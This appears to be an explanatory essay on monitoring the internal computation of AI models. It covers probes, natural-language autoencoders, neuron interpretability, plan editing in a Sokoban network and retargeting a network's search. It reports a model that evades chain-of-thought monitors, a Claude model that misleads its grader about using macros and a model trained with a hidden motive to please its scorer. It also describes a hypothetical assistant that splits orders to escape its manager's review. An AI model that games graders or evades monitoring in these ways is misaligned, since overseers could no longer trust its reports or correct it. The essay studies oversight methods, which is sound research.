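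The system card does not explain why Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not the reason, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct training pressure on that text. In November, the Russian business magazine Инк reported that a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the general decline in readable reasoning to architecture, training methods, efforts to save computing power and greater ability. Both statements can be true because readability and control over the text are different properties. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't calculate its depth or check how much the architecture contributed.

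Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Developers can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model with a long chain of thought. According to Инк, OpenAI had found earlier that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. But the smaller model needs more computing power, which adds up for a company that answers millions of requests.

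## The case for constraining the internal computation

A readable chain of thought reveals only the planning that a model has to write down. A network with limited depth can still make short plans or compare many plans at once. Some researchers therefore argue that if the danger comes from a search inside the network, the rule should apply to the search. Developers could watch for a forbidden kind of computation, change the plan or goal that the search uses, or build systems whose search runs in ordinary code. To raise an alarm, they only need to find activations that reliably accompany the forbidden computation, but they can't change a goal without knowing where the network stores it and which other parts use it.

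### Watching for a kind of computation

The internal rule that needs the least computation uses a probe. Developers train the probe on activations from runs in which the network did the forbidden thing and runs in which it did not. If the probe's score passes a threshold while the system is in use, the system stops or alerts a person. With 8,192 activations per token, scoring a token takes 8,192 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the model's own, so a probe can check every token.

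A probe can also detect harmful plans that never reach a check on outputs. In the earlier example of a thousand plans, a network that could predict the check's verdicts dropped every plan the check would have blocked, so the log showed nothing unusual. A probe that responded to harmful plans would still have reacted to them during the search.

False alarms are a problem when harmful plans are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful plans and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tasks. If one task in 100,000 involves a harmful plan, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful plan it catches. Raising the probe's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more harmful plans.

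Developers may also penalize high probe scores in training. Training can then lower the score by eliminating the forbidden plan, or by changing how the network represents the plan so that the probe no longer detects it. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so a probe used in training becomes less trustworthy as a monitor.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can only answer the question its makers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that doesn't need a question. They train two copies of a language model together. The first receives the activations from a single token and writes a description of them. The second sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training minimizes the average of

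‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount of what the activations contain.

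This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and later apply a KL penalty. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

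The tool has found reasoning that a model did not write down. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short names that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations included references to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead it. Neither appeared in the model's written output.

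Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a small Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to do whatever it believed the automatic scorer in its training would favour. This led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive in less than 3% of attempts when it had only other tools, and in only 12% to 15% when it could use the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity. The result also depended on which layer the tool read, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the motive behind them.

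The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Further training did not make false claims rarer. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no similar reference for claims about the model's reasoning, so they try to confirm those by other methods.

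Compute also limits how developers can use the tool. It generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so covering a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Developers could instead run a lightweight probe on every token and request descriptions only for the tokens it flags.

### When a readable fact plays no part in the decision

Some of what researchers can read in a network doesn't affect its behavior, as the misleading probes for rhymes and animals showed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where this matters for safety. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the conflict.

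The descriptions referred to deception at the token where Claude gave its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Other evidence suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own result. A rule that stopped the model whenever its activations represented deception would have stopped it here, even though deception apparently played no part in its choice.

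Researchers can edit a description to test whether it matters to a decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. In the description at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

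In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. When they added the resulting difference at a single token, odd answers became much more common, and random changes had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

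### Reading single neurons

Researchers could write more precise rules if they knew what each part of a network does. The smallest part they might study is a neuron, which is one unit in a layer and produces one activation. Many turned to features instead because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. It reports that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than features of the kind they used instead. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small groups of neurons handled the separate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

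Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture can have a single job. For example, one well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata argues that it detects pointed, V-like shapes. A preliminary study of a language model with 32 billion parameters treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. According to estimates reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

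In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. But thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer one. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, which is still a large increase. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that the work does not change the overall picture much.

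Even a high success rate for single neurons can leave gaps in a larger computation. If a computation uses 100 neurons and researchers understand each one with an independent probability of 97%, they will understand all 100 only

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. Cammarata expects the errors not to be independent, because each neuron that researchers understand helps to explain the ones connected to it, as in a crossword. If so, it may be easier to map a whole network first and look for deception afterwards than to search directly for a single "deception" signal.

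### Editing the plan

Because Taufeeque and colleagues knew where the Sokoban network's plan was, they could see why the network often fails on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 boards it had trained on. The values that mark a path weaken as the path gets longer, and they fade out after 10 to 15 squares.

To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's stored values by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. Before the change, it had solved the same layout at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30. A probe chose the moves on the large board because the final part of the network only fits small boards. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed results give 1.2 and show that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.

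To see why the factor matters so much, consider a simplified case in which a path's signal keeps 85% of its strength from one square to the next.

| Weights multiplied by | Strength kept per square | Strength after 10 squares | Strength after 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 102% | 122% | 221% |
| 1.4 | 119% | 569% | about 105,000% |

At 1.2, the signal lasts long enough to connect a distant box and target. At 1.4, every path grows rapidly, including the wrong ones, and the network can no longer erase its mistakes. (In the real network, the values can't grow without limit.)

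This edit made the network plan better, but the same knowledge also lets researchers disrupt its planning. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values that normally erase a blocked path with positive ones, and the network drew a route straight through a wall. They repeated the change in cases from 512 levels where a negative value seemed to be erasing a path. It protected the neighbouring part of the path 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for moves coming up soon.

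The most reliable edits, to the channels that hold only the agent's next move, changed that move more than 99% of the time. But they do little that a shield could not, because they replace one action and leave the longer plan in place.

Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also don't know how it decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. These gaps didn't prevent the edits above, but they would matter for a rule that had to cover every plan the network could form. GPT-2 XL is a much larger network, with 307,200 neurons.

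### Retargeting the search

Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes "retargeting the search", which means keeping a network's search but changing its goal. If a network has a general-purpose search, something inside it must specify what to search for. Researchers would find this specification and the network's own representation of the target the developers want, such as the user's intentions, then point the search at that target instead.

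If the charger in the earlier maze moves from A3 to C3, an engineer can update the search program by changing one stored location, and the program will then find the right route from every square. The table program does not store the charger's location, so the engineer would have to change three of its moves and add a fourth.

Retargeting would remove the reason to look for gaps in a rule, because harmful plans would score badly under the new goal. As evidence that a general search can exist, Wentworth notes that people can take on almost any task, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating a debate. People also break tasks into smaller ones and search for solutions to each, so researchers would change only the network's top-level goal and let it keep setting its own subgoals. Wentworth accepts that choosing the right goal would still be hard.

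*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that current networks are unlikely to contain a separate search module. A transformer can't run the same layer repeatedly within one pass, so it would need a new copy of the search procedure for every step, which would waste space. The essay argues that a messy collection of heuristics is more likely, which would leave researchers with no single goal to change. For example, it predicts that a language model would use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though a single search program could play both.

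The essay makes an exception for networks that can reuse their layers. The Sokoban network is one of these, so Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that it has an identifiable search procedure doesn't contradict the essay's prediction about ordinary transformers. Looped transformers also reuse layers, so they might develop a search that is easier to locate, but they would also have more capacity to run it.

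Even the Sokoban network has no single goal to edit. Eight channels mainly mark the targets, but the network's tendency to pick short routes comes only from the timing of its search. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both stopped two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route stopped three squares short.

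Critics of retargeting also expect training to give a search shortcuts that work only for its original goal. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the distance to the destination, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the destination is. If a network has both kinds of shortcut, it would still work after retargeting but search less well than before.

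Retargeting also needs nearly complete knowledge of the search. Researchers who understand only a few neurons can't safely replace a goal, but they can still build a useful monitor that raises an alarm when those neurons' activity suggests danger.

### Writing the search in ordinary code

Developers could write the search themselves instead of having to find one hidden in a network. An ordinary program would use one network to generate plans and another to predict their results, then score those results with a formula that people can read. Engineers could see every plan the program compares, and a limit such as a quantilizer's q would apply directly to the search.

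But the networks that such a program uses might also search internally. Leela's developers built its network to work with a separate search program, and the network still learned to look ahead on its own. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that AlphaGo Zero also plays Go very well without its search program.

The network that suggests the plans may also have more influence on the result than the program that compares them. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans and the program compares a million suggestions. Picking one plan out of all the possibilities takes

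log₂(10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 332 bits

of selection. The program's choice among the suggestions provides at most log₂(10⁶) ≈ 20 of these, so the other 312 come from the network. If the network tends to suggest plans that serve its own learned objective, a readable scoring formula can only pick the best of those. Retargeting has the same weakness if it changes how a network ranks plans but not how it comes up with them.

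Developers could reduce this problem by using shallow networks, which can do less internal search. But the strongest general assistants are large language models, which do not separate suggestions, predictions and goals in this way.

### Gaps in a rule on thoughts

Soares argues that a rule on a network's thoughts can have gaps even if it blocks every thought it was meant to block. If deceiving people would help a system reach its goal, that is a fact about the world, and the system may find ways to benefit from that fact without representing what it does as deception.

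Suppose an assistant orders office supplies, and its developers have trained it never to think about getting around its manager. Large orders take longer because the manager reviews them, but the assistant detects only the delay. It looks for a pattern and finds that small orders placed on Fridays go through quickly. It then splits its orders and sends them on Fridays, so the manager no longer reviews them. A monitor that checked each step would find delay statistics and an ordering schedule, but no reasoning about avoiding the manager.

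The developers can't forbid these steps, because the assistant needs the same skills for its ordinary work. Soares expects the problem to grow as systems get better at combining general skills in new ways. Nanda has a similar concern about single neurons. A neuron that detects pointed objects seems harmless, but combined with others it could be part of a dangerous plan.

A monitor could check the whole chain of steps instead of each one separately. To detect that splitting the orders avoids a review, it would need a model of the office as well as of the network. A shield needs the same kind of knowledge to recognise a harmful sequence of actions.

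Soares also assumes that avoiding the review helps the assistant reach its goal. If deception did not serve that goal, the same skills would not lead the assistant to deceive, so the argument is stronger against blocking thoughts than against changing goals. Soares accepts that either approach could work in principle but thinks both require a much deeper understanding of networks than developers have. The argument doesn't show how often such gaps would matter in practice, and monitors can still catch cruder cases, such as the false statement about macros.

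Harmful behaviour can arise even where there are no thoughts to monitor. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment and start again once they were outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some of them passed. He solved the problem by measuring how fast the organisms reproduced in the main simulation and removing those that sped up.
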